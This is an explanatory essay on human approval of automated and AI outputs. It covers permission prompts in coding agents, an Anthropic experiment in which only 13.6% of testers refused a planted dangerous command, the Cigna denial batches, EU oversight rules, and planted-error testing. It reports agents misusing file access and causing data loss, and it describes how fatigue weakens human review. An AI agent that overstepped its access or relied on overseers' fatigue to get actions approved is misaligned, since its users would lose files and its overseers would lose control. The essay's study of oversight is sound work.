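The experiment doesn't show that sceptics make better approvers, however, because four of its seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong figures and 35% of correct ones, and an enthusiast rejects 65% and 25%. In this experiment, the sceptic would score 71% and the enthusiast 69%. If only 1% of figures were wrong, the sceptic would score 65% and the enthusiast 75%. The sceptic would still catch more errors, but would also reject many more correct figures.

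The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came from trusting the supposed AI.

### Coding agents that ask permission

Coding agents edit files and run commands on their users' computers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems asked users to approve individual actions. One request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts. Users can avoid them by choosing "always allow", but then nobody reviews the later commands that the permission covers.

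Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. Many reports had several causes. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval (nicknamed "YOLO mode"), and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do.

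The second group of reports doesn't show that users were careless. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, and the danger may be inside the script, so someone could read every word on the screen and still have no reason to refuse. The counts also can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely post about the times it worked.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the sample was recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, so the true level of care may be lower.

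Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure proves that users approve commands without checking them, since at least 97% of the commands may have been fine. The rise may be due to improvements in the agent, or to users changing which commands it asked about, rather than to less checking.

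Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, and people have more reasons to dislike one. Users' settings are clearer evidence of reluctance to check. At some point, 62% of users have turned off the approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

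### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

Anthropic then tested an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. People caught six that the automated check missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to just 943.

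The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but people who see that many prompts may also click fastest from the start. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its own product, and doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check refused harmless commands in this experiment. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is hard to explain if most people were reading the prompts.

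The testers had little at stake because they worked in a test environment without projects of their own, whereas ordinary users have much more to lose. Of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that made clear whether files could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss. Many users turn off the prompts anyway, and a participant in Salerno and colleagues' interviews explained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Fatigue and the wish to finish can therefore lead people to approve without checking, even when their own files are at risk.

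Letting users set the rules in advance may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules beforehand. The rules blocked fewer actions outside the agent's task than either alternative. People set most rules to "ask", so they still got approval prompts, and people approved most of the actions that overstepped.

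### Insurance denials signed in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were signing denials of payment without opening patients' files. Software compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, a doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

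Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software only matched codes and didn't use AI, that the purpose was to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't prevent anyone from receiving care. (A denial could still leave a patient with the bill.)

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). The dispute was partly about whether a doctor's signature on the software's result was enough when the insurance plan said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge did not rule on whether the patients' account was true.

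The 1.2 seconds are strong evidence that the doctors weren't reading files, but Cigna's defence is partly that they didn't need to. An employer has to decide what an approval should confirm before judging whether the approver did the job. A second may be enough to confirm that two codes differ, but it is clearly not enough to decide whether a patient needed a test.

### What EU law asks of an approver

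The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the requirements, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and disregard or reverse outputs. The organisation using the system must give the job to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

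These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A company could train its approvers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they might still catch only one fault in seven, as Anthropic's testers did. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that oversight was effective.

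EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Under official guidance, a company can't avoid the restriction with a token human review, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so the restriction can apply even when a person gives the final approval.

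### What an approval record can show

A company can't identify rubber-stamping from the approval rate or overall accuracy. The table shows results for four approvers when 1% of outputs are faulty. The figures for the last two approvers are invented.

| Approver | Faulty outputs refused | Sound outputs refused | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
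| Refuses 1% at random | 1% | 1% | 98.0% |
| Checks carefully | 80% | 2% | 97.8% |
| Reads everything, but doesn't know the subject | 15% | 10% | 89.3% |

The careful approver is less accurate than the one who approves everything, and would rank lower under any bonus scheme based on accuracy. Agreement between approvers is no better a measure, as the earlier example of two approvers and 100 outputs showed.

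The gap between the first two columns, which Raykar and Yu square to get their spammer score, is much more useful. It is 78 percentage points for the careful approver and zero for the first two approvers, so refusing a few outputs at random to look busy doesn't widen the gap.

A small gap doesn't show its cause. The fourth approver in the table works hard but needs training or a different job, while someone who read only half of the outputs, but with great skill, would have a much larger gap. The company should also look at which faults people miss. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, anyone who compared the figure with the table could spot swapped digits, but only someone who understood the accounting rules could spot a figure that broke them. An approver who misses swapped digits probably isn't checking, while one who misses only the figures that break the rules probably doesn't know enough.

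Approval times are easier to collect, and an employer can compare them with the time it takes to read the output, as with raters. A fast approval can still be reasonable, for example when the command only lists files and the user has seen it a hundred times.

Beck and colleagues' results show that a long approval time is weak evidence of an accurate judgment. Their participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. Total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower people did somewhat better after adjustment for other differences.

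To calculate the gap in refusals, the company needs to know which outputs were faulty. An expert could re-check a random sample, but at a fault rate of 1%, that would mean checking about 1,400 outputs to find 14 faults. Waiting for complaints takes less work but misses faults that nobody notices.

### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a known fault that an employer inserts into the outputs under review to see whether the approver notices. Airports in many countries already test baggage screeners this way. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a fake weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it immediately learns that it was fake. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

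An approver must catch 14 out of 14 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 20% of errors. Someone who misses 20% has a 5.5% chance of catching 13 in a row (0.8¹³) and a 4.4% chance of catching 14 (0.8¹⁴). If the approver misses one, the test needs 22 planted errors, with the other 21 caught.

| To show that the approver misses fewer than | Planted errors, all caught | Planted errors, all but one caught |
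| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |

It takes far fewer planted errors to expose someone who isn't checking. An approver who normally catches 80% of such errors has only a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row. To measure a whole team, an employer can give each person one planted error, as Anthropic did with 1,053 people. This measured the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points, but was weak evidence about any one person.

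Planted errors can also make people better at finding real ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Students found a larger share of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers added displays with known targets and showed them the answer afterwards. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. But in one version the researchers added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays, which an employer would probably find expensive.

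The improvement depends on what the employer plants. When people had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter was greater the more often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the usual planted target, but didn't inspect more of the display. An approver who keeps seeing planted mistakes in figures may therefore get better at finding wrong figures without getting better at noticing a missing paragraph. The test result also only measures how well people catch the kinds of fault the employer planted.

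Planting errors may also make people check more carefully than they otherwise would, because it makes errors more common. If one output in 100 is already faulty and the employer plants one more error per 100, errors become about twice as common. Planting them less often reduces this effect but makes the test take longer. An approver who reviews 200 outputs a day would see 14 planted errors in seven working days at a rate of one per 100, or in 70 working days at one per 1,000.

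Other studies are less encouraging. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues describe trying seven ways to reduce missed rare targets, including making people answer more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image. An employer who can afford a second approver may not gain much accuracy from planted errors, though the errors would still help measure whether both approvers are checking the outputs.

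The employer must also make sure planted errors never take effect. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so a tester who approved the dangerous command could do no harm. With a letter or a medical record, the employer must restore the correct version whatever the approver decides. Approvers should know that tests take place, but not when. Otherwise they may feel tricked, and could waste hours investigating a fault that never existed.

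### Fewer and clearer requests

Approvers have limited attention, and measuring how much they miss doesn't increase it. A company can instead ask for approval less often, and only for decisions where a person might reasonably say no.

Software can screen out routine requests before a person reviews the rest. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a sample of 52 dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. At those rates, the check would stop about eight dangerous requests and four harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 12 would have time to read each one, and about two-thirds of them would be dangerous, compared with 1% of all requests. Nobody would review the one or two dangerous requests that the check let through.

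Whether the automated check is an improvement depends on how carefully people checked before. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure. When Anthropic's version blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route without involving a person. The system returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

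Approval requests should also show the effect of an action. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. At the end of a session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and can discard the changes. The agent can also check its own work. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted users less.

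Undo can't help once a program has read a password and sent it elsewhere, so the system asks before allowing access to sensitive files. If a single review at the end lists 300 changed files, people could also approve it without checking. Listing deletions and any changes outside the project first would help.

Refusing should take as little effort as approving. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the agent's whole approach, so that they don't have to start again over one doubtful command. They also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A user who has clicked "yes" 40 times may trust the agent, or may have stopped reading the requests.
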